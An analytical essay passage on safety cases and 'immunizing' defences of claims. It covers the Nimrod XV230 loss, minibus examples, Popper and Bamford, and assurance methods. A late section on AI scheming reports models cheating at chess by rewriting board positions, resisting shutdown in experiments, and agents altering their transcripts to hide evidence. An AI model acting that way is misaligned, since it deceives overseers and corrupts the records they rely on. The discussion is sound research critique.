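Both replies have parallels in the history of the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, though neither is as clear-cut as in the minibus example. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board were killed. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) reports that the crew received two warnings within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling in mid-air. They could not reach the fire, and the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning.

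Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, had investigated the loss at the defence secretary's request and reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He had no doubt that a hot-air duct low in the fuselage ignited the fire. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. The manufacturers had introduced the flaws in three steps, fitting the original duct in about 1969, adding more hot-air equipment in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

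The Nimrod's makers and owners drew up its safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the defence company, carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. The technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. It is hard to be sure what would have happened, but his claim is more plausible than most of this kind because the safety case already listed the duct's fire hazard, as Hazard H73.

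Matching parts of this history to Popper's stratagem is an interpretation, and several parts fit other moves better or fit none.

#### The warning of 1998

The clearest attack on a critic came before work on the safety case began. In 1997 two senior RAF officers ordered an independent review of how the RAF maintained the Nimrod and kept it fit to fly. In its report of 24 July 1998, the review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to sustain its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft, and that this was hazardous.

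According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, the notes of a meeting that September dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". An official brief in October regretted that some of the report reflected "crewroom gossip/whinges rather than factual data".

These remarks object both to a lack of evidence and to the rank of the people who were worried ("crew-room level"). The first objection can be fair, and the officials could have followed it up by counting the staff, their years of experience and the aircraft fit to fly. Rank is a strange reason to ignore people in the crew room, since they were well placed to know whether they were short of colleagues. The chapter quotes only these phrases, so the officials may also have had more specific reasons.

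Haddon-Cave thought the warnings had proved prescient, and he heard many of the same concerns from ordinary RAF staff when he visited the Nimrods' base ten years later. But the passages he quotes from the 1998 report are about people, money and the strain of keeping old aircraft flying, and do not mention the duct. Taking the report seriously would have made it more likely that somebody examined the aircraft carefully, but it would not have pointed anyone to the fault.

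#### "Safe anyway"

The people who drew up the safety case mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave found that this assumption turned the work into a paperwork exercise.

Thirty good years are some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than they appear when the danger is rare. Suppose a design flaw destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average. By the Poisson formula, the probability of 30 years without such a loss is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The Nimrod's record was also shorter than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989 and the fleet had flown with it for only about 12 years by 2001. At the same rate, the probability of 12 years without a loss is e^(−12/30), or about 0.67. A fleet with the fatal flaw would therefore probably have had a clean record when the safety case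 began. The aircraft were also getting older, and the RAF had started to use them more heavily in the late 1990s.

The assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway resembles the unequal standards of evidence that protect a claim by requiring less support for reassuring results than for alarming ones. It involved no attack on a critic and no promise of a later answer. It also helps to explain why nobody felt much urgency about unfinished work, because an open hazard on an aircraft already assumed to be safe looks like a gap in the paperwork.

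#### The hazards that BAE Systems left open

At the end of its two phases, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards, including H73, were in both groups, so the share with something unfinished was at least 40 per cent but less than 70 per cent. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for "further work".

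This part of the record best fits the promise of a later answer. "Further work" has no date and no stated result that would count as failure. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off.

The fit is still imperfect, because someone who promises a missing derivation at least admits that it is missing, so a critic can refuse to wait. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately not told the project team, its customer, how much of the work was unfinished. If he was right, this was worse than deferring an answer, because the company kept its customer from seeing how many answers were outstanding. The intent is Haddon-Cave's finding and can't be inferred from the structure of the safety argument, since a form with 40 per cent of its entries open looks the same whether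 its authors were hiding the gaps or had run out of time.

The customer could also have found the gaps. According to Haddon-Cave, the project team failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully.

#### An adviser who raised no objection

QinetiQ was supposed to act as the critic of BAE Systems' work, but it sent an inadequately briefed person to the crucial handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

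Nobody had to discredit the assessor, QinetiQ, because it did not object. Its signature made the safety case look independently supported. But a signature is evidence only to the extent that the assessor would have refused to sign a bad safety case. QinetiQ would apparently have signed this one whatever the reports contained, so its approval should not have raised anyone's confidence.

This failure was neglect, not a stratagem. It is less surprising given the culture Haddon-Cave describes in his speech, in which the ministry rewarded conformity over awkward questions and had a great many committees dealing with safety. Such an organisation seldom needs to attack its critics, because few people become critics. Haddon-Cave recommends having a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room.

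#### How the fire hazard became "Tolerable"

The project team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding hazards. It classed the risk from H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. Army Technology reports that George Baber, who led the team, told the inquest that it had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". He said the team should have graded the likelihood higher, which would have led to further action.

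The team had reasons to expect fuel near the duct. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and Haddon-Cave thought people had come to accept this, as NASA's managers did with falling foam. FlightGlobal reports that the RAF's own board of inquiry similarly found that the ministry had failed to fully recognise the risks of fuel leaks for around two decades. Nobody had monitored the trend in leaks or analysed past duct failures.

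An example with invented numbers shows why those figures mattered. Suppose fuel leaks into the compartment on 1 flight in 1,000, and 1 leak in 100 reaches exposed hot metal and catches fire. The fleet would then have one fire in every 100,000 flights. If leaks were ten times as common, it would have one in every 10,000. A team that does not know how often the aircraft leaks cannot know which fire rate it is accepting, so it has no basis for calling a fire "improbable".

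In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture was new evidence about the same system, and by his dating it came before the safety case was complete. But nobody is known to have given a reason to dismiss it, and failing to react to evidence is different from arguing that it should be rejected.

The "Tolerable" rating was therefore a plain error. The project team applied ordinary words wrongly. It did not change what "improbable" or "tolerable" meant, as NASA's officials did with "safety factor", and it gave no excuse that could explain away a fire. Its effect on readers of the safety case was still serious, because a rating in a table makes a question look answered even when the work needed to answer it has been deferred.

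#### Overworked people

Haddon-Cave gives a good deal of evidence for a more ordinary explanation of the affair. BAE Systems planned its work poorly and rushed it. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision. From 2000 the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years, while supporting aircraft over Iraq and Afghanistan and going through repeated reorganisations. Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed the layer of senior officers above him.

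Haddon-Cave says these pressures partly explain the personal failures but do not excuse them. The pressures also limit how much Popper's idea of stratagems can explain here, because a stratagem is a reply to an objection, and nobody is known to have objected to the handling of H73 before the fire. Most of what went wrong with that hazard happened because too few people were looking at it.

### What the companies and the ministry replied

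The day after the review appeared, BAE Systems acknowledged "a number of failings" in how it had applied its internal procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) adds that the company had already learned from its mistakes and made improvements, but does not name the improvements. The company did not say whether it accepted the much graver finding that it had deliberately withheld the scale of the open hazards, so its apology is not an admission of that.

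BAE Systems also told reporters that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This claim has some basis, since enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, most of the wreckage later disappeared, and investigators had to choose between several possible sources of fuel. But the uncertainty does not help the safety case, because in every account the fuel caught fire on the same duct, and BAE Systems had left that duct's fire hazard open.

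QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report before replying in detail. This too was a promise of a later answer, but a reasonable one, because the report had only just come out and QinetiQ was not asking anyone to believe anything in the meantime. The Ministry of Defence apologised for its own mistakes and the RAF's.

An archived news story, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, quotes Haddon-Cave as writing that BAE Systems had been "a company in denial" throughout his review. Outsiders can hardly check this claim about the company's attitude. His finding about the 40 per cent is more useful because BAE Systems could have refuted it by producing the completed analyses.

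### Doubting a critic for a good reason

Haddon-Cave was himself hard on one critic of the Nimrod, the coroner who held the inquest. The coroner had recommended that the RAF ground the fleet until it had made certain repairs, and had accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected both the recommendation and the accusation, but he gave reasons. He wrote that the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of "as low as reasonably practicable", the standard that many British safety cases use for acceptable risk, and that the coroner's finding about the source of the fuel did not fit the evidence before him.

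Someone who doubts this can compare the coroner's use of the phrase with the official guidance, and the finding about the fuel with the evidence at the inquest, whatever their opinion of coroners. Even so, an error in the coroner's reasoning shows only that he had not established that the fleet should stay on the ground, not that it was safe to fly. To argue that it was safe, Haddon-Cave relied on other things, mainly the changes the RAF had made since the accident.

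His own review could be dismissed in the same way, as an inside job. Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it had no statutory powers, was based in the ministry's building and was partly staffed by the ministry. Pennington thinks its conclusions, and the fact that it named people, leave no doubt about its independence. Those are the right grounds for judging independence, although a harsh report can also be wrong.

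An anonymous and undated critique, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the Review was partly wrong. It says that regulations already required a continuous safety case for the Nimrod, so Baber should have inherited one, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning the work. It also accuses Haddon-Cave of leaving out evidence that contradicted him. Anonymity is a poor reason to ignore the point about the regulations, because people can look up old regulations. If the critique is right, some of the blame belongs to officials from before 1998, though BAE Systems would still have left H73 open.

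### When a promise of later work is legitimate

Safety engineers cannot finish everything before a system first operates, so they must defer some work. An honest deferral, unlike a bare promise, has a date, an owner, a defined result that would count as failure, and restrictions on operation until the work is complete.

Suppose the minibus company has not yet worked out how often hard braking throws standing passengers to the floor. It could write that its head of braking will carry out 200 emergency stops by 30 June, with test dummies standing in the aisle. If a dummy falls in more than two of those stops, the company will withdraw the safety claim. Until the tests are finished, every passenger has to sit, the minibuses keep below 20 km/h, and the company reports the top-level claim as not yet established.

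The date makes it possible for the promise to fail, and the owner is someone critics can ask. Without a failure criterion, the company could call eight falls an encouraging result. The restriction protects passengers while they wait and gives the company a reason to hurry. If the fleet has three injury collisions per million kilometres and drives a million kilometres a year, a six-month delay without the restriction would result in about 1.5 injury collisions on average, compared with 0.5 for a fleet at the limit.

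A promised answer needs more than a due date and an owner. NASA's inquiry into the foam strike on STS-112 had both, but the shuttles kept flying while it was open, even after the answer was overdue.

AIN (2008), an aviation news outlet, reports that after the accident the RAF suspended in-flight refuelling of the Nimrod and stopped using some of its hot-air systems. The ministry also introduced more thorough inspections. The first two measures addressed the most likely source of the fuel and the source of ignition. The project team could have asked for both in 2004, as a temporary condition for leaving H73 open while somebody collected the figures on leaks. Without refuelling, the Nimrods could not have stayed in the air as long to support troops on the ground, but officers would then have weighed that loss against a fire risk they knew they were taking.

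The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* covers part of this. Engineers use a hazard log to record each hazard and what they have done about it. The guidance tells them to close and mark a hazard that no longer matters rather than delete it, and to review the log regularly. This keeps old promises on record, so a reviewer can see how long a hazard has been open and how often its date has moved. If an owner has moved the date twice, the reviewer has good reason to ask for tighter restrictions before agreeing to a third change.

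## Telling a legitimate revision from an immunizing move

Engineers are supposed to revise a safety case when they learn something new, and an honest revision can look just like an immunizing move. For example, two minibus operators might both delete rain from the conditions their safety cases cover, but one also keeps its minibuses in the depot on wet days, while the other changes nothing else. The edits are identical, so a reviewer has to find out what each operator changed besides the safety case.

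### Five questions about a change

1. Does the revised claim rule out more than the old one, as much, or less?
2. Can the added part fail a test of its own?
3. Has the revised claim passed a test on evidence that did not prompt the revision?
4. Did the company openly withdraw the old claim?
5. Did the operation change along with the claim?

The questions about content and testing adapt Popper's counter-rules and Lakatos's standard for progress in science. The question about withdrawal follows from Popper's ban on secretly changing what words mean. The question about operation has no counterpart in physics, because a theory has no passengers who could be hurt. The list as a whole is an interpretation and does not come from any safety standard.

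It is too easy to give an addition a test of its own. *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (Bamford, 1989) quotes Popper's point that anyone can make a bad theory testable by attaching an unrelated prediction to it. The minibus company could claim that its buses are safe except in rain and that the town's next mayor will be a dentist. Popper therefore also wanted a theory to pass some of its new tests, and Lakatos counted a change as progress only if some of its new predictions came true. Even that is not quite enough, because the test has to bear on the part that the company added. If a dentist won the election, the company would still have learned nothing about how rain affects its buses.

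A revision can be good without ruling out more than the old claim. The Neptune hypothesis replaced the assumption that only the known planets noticeably disturbed Uranus, and Bamford points out that it ruled out no more than that assumption had. On this view, it was a good revision because astronomers could test it.

A revision is not an immunizing move if the new claim rules out as much as the old one and the same kinds of evidence count against it. If the new claim rules out less, the reviewer should ask whether the company is protecting the old claim or has given it up. A company that announces that its claim failed and replaces it with a narrower one has given up the old claim, so that revision is not an immunizing move either. The narrower claim may still be a poor one, so it needs its own tests, and the company has to run its buses only under the conditions the claim covers.

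### An interlock, a sensor and a speed limit

Suppose four of the nine collisions happened when a minibus pulled away from a stop and hit someone stepping off the kerb. The company fits every minibus with an interlock that cuts motor power while a separate radar detects a person just in front. It keeps the limit of one injury collision per million kilometres and adds a claim that the interlock works at least 99 times in 100.

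Engineers can test the added claim in a yard with dummies. An interlock that failed 1 time in 100 would have a probability of only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 of working 300 times in a row, so 300 successes would support the claim fairly well. But the main claim is about injuries on the road, and testing it requires new journeys. The company announces that seven or more collisions in the next 3 million kilometres will count against the main claim. If the interlock makes no difference and the fleet still averages nine collisions over that distance, the probability of seven or more is about 0.79. The company would avoid this test if it subtracted four collisions from the old record and presented the other five as the record of the new design.

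The revised claim covers less than the original because it excludes minibuses without an interlock. Philosophers discuss the same kind of loss using the example of bread. In August 1951 at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread, and the usual explanation is ergot, a poisonous fungus that grows on grain. "Bread nourishes if the baker has kept ergot out of the grain" rules out less than "Bread nourishes", since a poisonous loaf made from infected grain no longer contradicts it. Bamford counts this revision as progress. People who eat bread lose nothing by it as long as bakers keep ergot out of their grain, just as passengers lose nothing by the narrower claim if every minibus has the interlock.

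Now suppose that two of the nine collisions appear only in one minibus's log. Its software enters an injury whenever the impact sensor records a hard enough blow. An engineer tests the sensor in a workshop and finds that it reports a collision when the minibus drives over a pothole. Camera footage confirms that the minibus hit nothing on either occasion, so the engineer removes both entries. The remaining seven collisions still count against the claim at the 5 per cent cut-off.

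The engineer then tests the sensors on the other minibuses and finds one that misses real impacts. Repair and hospital records show an injury collision that this sensor did not log, so the count rises to eight. The claim has not changed and the company has nothing to withdraw, but it should publish both counts. In a similar example from Bamford, biologists study penguins with remote cameras and discover that some of the film was defective. They should reject what that film seemed to show, even if they can learn less from the remaining photographs.

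Finally, suppose that six of the nine collisions happened above 30 km/h. The company lowers the top speed from 40 to 30 km/h and enforces the new limit in software. This narrows the claim, so the company withdraws the old one and tells the town why. If speed was the problem, emergency stops that end within a metre of a person should become rarer on the same streets. The company can count those stops within weeks, without waiting for injuries. If they do not become rarer, its explanation is probably wrong.

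Bamford describes how engineers narrowed a law of physics in this way. In 1679 Robert Hooke published the law that a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it. Early in the nineteenth century, people discovered that the law stops holding beyond a certain stress, called the elastic limit. They also noticed that railway axles sometimes broke under loads they had carried safely for years. Engineers learned how the breaking stress falls as the number of stress reversals rises, rather than just listing the broken axles as exceptions. Anyone can test this relationship on a new piece of metal. The fall eventually levels off in steel but not in aluminium, as the Comet airliner crashes showed in the early 1950s.

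### Sixteen versions of one claim

The engineers in the earlier examples each proposed one change to the minibus claim: counting only collisions that the minibus caused, requiring attendants to take over within two seconds, leaving out journeys with damaged logs, and excluding rain. The company can accept or reject each change, so it can choose from 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the claim. The nine collisions count against the original version, but under each of the other fifteen, with the limit still at one per million kilometres, too few collisions remain to count against the claim.

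This happens partly because each engineer picked a change that suited the record. But having a choice of versions would protect a dangerous fleet even if the changes had nothing to do with the collisions. Suppose the minibuses' true rate is three injury collisions per million kilometres, three times the limit. Over 3 million kilometres, the probability that they have fewer than seven such collisions, and so pass under the original claim, is only about 0.21.

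Now suppose each of the four changes leaves out a third of all journeys at random. Together they leave

(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20

of the distance, or about 0.6 million kilometres. A fleet at the limit would average 0.6 collisions over that distance, and it would take three to count against the claim at the 5 per cent cut-off. The dangerous fleet averages about 1.8 and has about a 0.74 probability of having two or fewer. An engineer who can choose among all 16 versions after seeing the record therefore has at least that chance of finding one that passes.

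If the company picks a version of the claim first and then tests it on new journeys, the engineer can no longer choose a version to fit the existing record. But the test is still weaker, because the exclusions leave a claim that rules out less. A claim that covers a fifth of the distance needs about 15 million kilometres of service to be tested as severely as the original was in 3 million.

### Whether anyone can avoid a refutation

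Bamford argues that the idea of avoiding a refutation is incoherent. A refutation is a proof that a theory is false, so a true theory has no refutation to avoid. Once someone has refuted a theory, it is false whatever its defenders do next.

Bamford thinks people who believe that redefining a term can save a refuted theory are confusing a sentence with the proposition it expresses. Someone who redefines "swan" to exclude black birds can keep saying "All swans are white", but the sentence now expresses a different proposition, and the old one is still false. Bamford also objects to the word "immunization", because a vaccinated cat is still the same cat, whereas an "immunized" theory is a different theory.

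Bamford is right about propositions, and his argument helps show that an immunizing move saves the wording of the claim and whatever depends on that wording. The town licensed the minibuses because of a sentence in a document. If the company changes what "collision" means, the evidence against the proposition the town relied on is just as strong, but the sentence and the licence stay in place and the buses keep running. Bamford accepts that people can protect a belief, for instance by refusing to look at arguments against it, and an approval can survive in a similar way.

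He also complains that Popper uses "refutation" for something weaker than proof. But a company can dodge a strong objection just as it can dodge a proof, and people in safety work usually have only strong objections.

### No agreed definition of "ad hoc"

Philosophers have tried for decades to define the bad kind of ad hoc change, and *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (Smid, 2022) gives counterexamples to all the usual proposals. Popper thought that such changes could not be tested, but an experiment in 1931 refuted his own example, the contraction hypothesis. Others thought that bad changes lacked independent evidence, but this criterion would have wrongly ruled out the Neptune hypothesis at first. Bad changes can also deal with more than one case. For example, a mathematician could remove a whole family of paradoxes by declaring that every property defines a set except where this would cause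 a paradox.

Smid proposes that a solution is ad hoc if it fails to explain how the problem arose or has no good explanation behind it, provided that one can reasonably demand both. "All bread nourishes, except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951" is true as far as anyone knows, but it doesn't explain why that bread was different. The explanation that ergot had infected the grain does, and people in other villages can take warning from it. Bamford points out that someone who believed the exception without this explanation would expect another batch of bread made with the same infected grain to be nourishing.

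Engineers can use the five questions even if philosophers cannot define an ad hoc change, because answering them doesn't require accusing anyone of making one. None of the questions uses the term or depends on why someone proposed a change. For example, a reviewer can find out whether the company tested an interlock without deciding whether the interlock was ad hoc. Two reviewers may still disagree about how much testing is enough, but they will know that this is the point in dispute.

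Smid's demand for an explanation is still useful, because engineers can use an explanation to predict where else the failure will occur. If the company blames a collision on low sun shining into the camera, they can check every street that faces the sunset, but they can't tell from "unusual conditions in Market Street" which other streets to avoid. A safety reviewer should not make an explanation compulsory, though, because it is sensible for an operator to stop its buses in the rain before anyone knows why they crash. An explanation can also be convincing and wrong, as with the faulty switch that the Therac-25's maker suspected at Hamilton, so it needs testing like any other addition.

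### When the weaker claim is the true one

Science often advances by claiming less. Bamford argues from Hooke's law that a theory's content is not a virtue in itself, because a theory that rules out more is better only if it is true. The minibus company's weaker claim, "at most four injury collisions per million kilometres", fits the record of nine in 3 million and may well be true, so it seems perverse to criticise the company for retreating to it from a false claim.

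The company should weaken its claim from at most one injury collision per million kilometres to at most four. The new claim is acceptable as a statement about the minibuses, but it doesn't support the town's decision to license them, so the town has to decide again. The town relied on the original claim and might have refused if the company had said four.

Bamford's discussion of the bread also suggests how to narrow a claim without losing information. He notes that the theory rules out less than it originally did if it only makes an exception for the French batch, but not if it also states that this batch did not nourish. The minibus company can likewise limit its safety claim to dry weather and state next to it that the fleet had six injury collisions per million kilometres in rain.

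### Judging each theory on its merits

Some critics of conspiracy theories call them "self-sealing" because believers can explain away any evidence as part of the cover-up. Many philosophers reject this charge. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, describes the dominant view among philosophers as particularism, the position that we should judge each theory on its own merits. Particularists point out that the Duhem problem lets people rescue any theory, including a scientific one, and that real conspirators do hide evidence. Anyone who had dropped the Watergate allegations at the first denial would have missed an actual conspiracy.

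Others take intermediate positions. Boudry defends a moderate version of the view that conspiracy theories deserve some suspicion from the start. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. Napolitano, in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, treats self-insulation as a way of holding a belief. She accepts that believers in a conspiracy should expect some contrary evidence, because the conspirators may have planted it, but argues that this can't justify resisting all of it.

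A particularist can use the five questions, because they apply to one change at a time and do not condemn any kind of claim in advance. The particularists' best argument is a useful warning to reviewers not to reject an engineer's explanation just because it protects the claim, since a sensor may really be broken. Napolitano's point limits this warning, because an engineer who blames a broken sensor after every collision has stopped learning from them.

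### When good behaviour counts as concealment

People who claim that a system is dangerous can protect that claim in the same ways. Suppose a critic says that an AI model is hiding harmful aims. When the model behaves well in a test, the critic replies that it recognised the test. When it then behaves well in ordinary use, the critic says it is waiting for a better opportunity. No behaviour could contradict this claim. The explanation "It recognised the test" is an alibi clause if the only evidence for it is the model's good behaviour.

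The critic may still be right, because a model with hidden aims might well behave in tests. What the critic cannot do is count both good and bad behaviour as evidence of danger. By the rules of probability,

P(danger) = P(danger | good) · P(good) + P(danger | bad) · P(bad)

where P(danger | good) is the probability of danger after a test in which the model behaves well. The probability before the test is therefore an average of the probabilities after each possible result. If a bad result would raise it, a good result must lower it.

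A good test result may only slightly lower the probability that a model is hiding harmful aims. Suppose a critic puts that probability at 10 per cent. The critic expects such a model to misbehave in 20 per cent of tests, and a harmless one to do so by mistake in 2 per cent. A bad result then raises the probability to about 53 per cent, and a good one lowers it to about 8 per cent, so the critic can reasonably stay worried after a good result. If the critic instead believes that the model recognises every test and never slips, a good result provides almost no evidence, but a bad one refutes that belief, because a perfect concealer would not have misbehaved.

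*Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, an online discussion of the belief that AI models will secretly pursue their own aims, suggests the same check. The check is whether the observations behind that belief are much more probable if it is true than if it is false.

### The dispute over AI scheming

Researchers say an AI model is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users do not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of language without working out how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers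 had been unconsciously prompting him.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, such as a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. They do not mention immunization, but several of their examples fit it. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as cheating, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Under that rule, playing badly counts as evidence of cheating. The study also had much better evidence, since OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74 per cent of its games.

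In other studies, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also gave it a conflicting instruction, such as to shut itself down. They reported occasional resistance to shutdown as a sign of danger. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model a similar conflict about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much between desserts, the shutdown result may show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently.

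Summerfield and colleagues also question the evidence for evaluation awareness, a model's supposed knowledge that someone is testing it. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing where its own computer is. Evaluation awareness is the usual reason for distrusting a model's good behaviour, so a critic who gives that reason needs evidence that the model recognised the test in question and behaved differently because of it.

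Summerfield and colleagues say the research was too weak to support strong claims either way, and they want better research because they take the risk seriously. Some later work accepts much of this criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) acknowledges that many experiments lack hypotheses and differ too much from real use, and it calls for more evidence of what models tend to do, as opposed to what they can do. It still finds that the research points to worrying behaviour.

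*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests, makes it possible for an accusation of scheming to fail. An evaluator scores separate aspects of a model's reasoning and actions, gives a zero where the written reasoning contains no evidence of concealment, and has to compute the verdict from these scores. This stops the evaluator from treating a lack of evidence as a sign that the model hid its scheming well. But a model that concealed its aims without writing anything down would also get that zero.

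Reports from 2026 also describe behaviour that is hard to explain as a harmless mistake. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarises an independent investigation of AI agents that joined in activity outside their permitted scope. Some tried to alter their own transcripts to remove evidence that they had seen an answer they should not have had. Such an attempt is positive evidence of concealment, unlike good behaviour, which a harmless model would also show. It does not establish that the agents had a long-term aim, since they may only have been trying to get a good score.

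### Observations that would separate the explanations

The main rival explanations lead to different predictions. Those in the table are inferences from the dispute, and none of them is certain.

| What researchers look at | The model hides harmful aims | The model follows conflicting instructions | The model makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when the prompt suggests that nobody is watching | Gets worse | Stays the same if the instructions do | Stays the same |
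| The same conflict in a harmless story, such as the dessert example | Misbehaviour mostly disappears | The model wavers just as much | Errors continue |
| Wrong answers in a test of ability | Cluster where a high score would lead to restrictions | Appear where an instruction calls for them | Show no such pattern |
| The model's own records | The model deletes or alters incriminating parts | The model alters them only if an instruction favours it | Any damage is unrelated to misconduct |

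A hypothetical experiment illustrates the first row. Researchers give a model 400 similar tasks. In 200 of them, chosen at random, they include a convincing sign that nobody will check the result. The model breaks a rule in 18 of those tasks and in 4 of the others. If the sign made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven in the same direction would be about 0.002. This would be good evidence that the model behaves differently when it seems that nobody will check the result. Researchers would still need the other comparisons to find out why.

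If the two groups had come out the same, a critic could say that the model saw through the sign. That might be true, and researchers could check it separately, for example by testing whether stronger and weaker signs of supervision change the model's behaviour on tasks where nobody suspects a harmful aim. But the critic should say before the experiment which result would count against the claim of danger. A critic who changes the claim afterwards should test the new version on new tasks, just as the minibus company should test a revised claim on new journeys.

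A critic can also make the more modest objection that a developer's tests would not have detected a model that behaves well only when watched. This objection needs much less evidence, and because it is a criticism of the developer's safety argument, it can be correct even if the model is harmless. The developer can answer it by showing that the tests would detect such a model, for instance by running them on one deliberately trained to behave this way. Until then, a regulator can refuse to rely on the tests without believing that the model is scheming.

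## Exposing immunizing moves in safety case reviews

A reviewer has to notice a change to a safety claim before judging it, and in a long safety case a few altered words are easy to miss. Safety engineers have developed several methods for recording doubts about an argument and the responses to those doubts. These methods have a broader purpose than catching immunizing moves, but the records can help a reviewer find one.

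### Eliminating reasons for doubt

In eliminative argumentation, people are justified in believing a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated reasons for doubting it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, take this idea from Francis Bacon and sort the reasons for doubt, or defeaters, by what they attack. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Tweety may be a penguin, which would contradict the conclusion (a rebutting defeater). Tweety may be a bat, which would make the evidence wrong (an undermining defeater). Or Tweety may be too young to fly, in which case the evidence is right but does not support the conclusion (an undercutting defeater).

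If engineers have listed n doubts and eliminated i of them, they write their confidence as i|n, read "i out of n". This is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true.

The main example is a keypad for entering settings on a medical device. Engineers claim that its markings are unambiguous, because a design review found no ambiguities and the logs contain no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues list six doubts:

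- The reviewers may have looked at an outdated design.
- They may have carried out the review badly.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- Too few people may have tried the keypad.
- Those people may have been unlike the real users.
- They may have used it in unusual conditions.

The engineers have eliminated the first four of the six doubts, so their confidence is 4|6. Under this method, a successful test adds no confidence until someone states which doubt it removes. An engineer who wanted to leave out the minibus journeys with damaged logs would have to write down a doubt about those logs, and a reviewer could then ask for evidence.

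But engineers also have to decide when to stop, and they may stop too early. In the keypad example, they eliminate the doubt about the review by claiming that the reviewers followed accepted practice, and treat this claim as needing no further support. That is harmless in an illustration, but the minibus company could do the same by answering the doubt "attendants may react too slowly" with the claim "we train attendants to react within two seconds". This would remove the doubt from its list even if attendants were late for a quarter of the surprise alarms.

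The company could also improve its score by adding four trivial doubts and eliminating them, which turns 4|6 into 8|10. Goodenough and colleagues partly guard against this by focusing more on the remaining doubts than on the total. Reviewers still need to read those doubts, because the company could merge two serious ones into one. Even a perfect score covers only the doubts that somebody thought of.

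### Doubts and assumptions in Assurance 2.0

The method in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision to use the system. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares the role of defeaters to that of falsification in science.

Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the engineers change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. If they refute the doubt, they can keep it as a comment for later reviewers. The method's software, Clarissa, can store the safety case as it stood before and after a change. Engineers can also note how they handled each doubt, for instance by considering it out of scope or adding an assumption to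 the claim. Either response could be an immunizing move, so these notes are a good place for a reviewer to start.

The software can still accept an untested assumption. It normally marks a claim without support as unsupported, but it treats the claim as true if engineers have designated it an assumption. They have to justify the designation, and only a person can judge whether the justification is good. Suppose a reviewer doubts that attendants react in time. The company adds the assumption that they take over within two seconds, writes a sentence defending it and marks the doubt as resolved. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can answer a doubt about a missing assumption by supplying the assumption and "possibly" evidence for it. A reviewer should therefore list every assumption that engineers added in response to a doubt and ask how they tested it.

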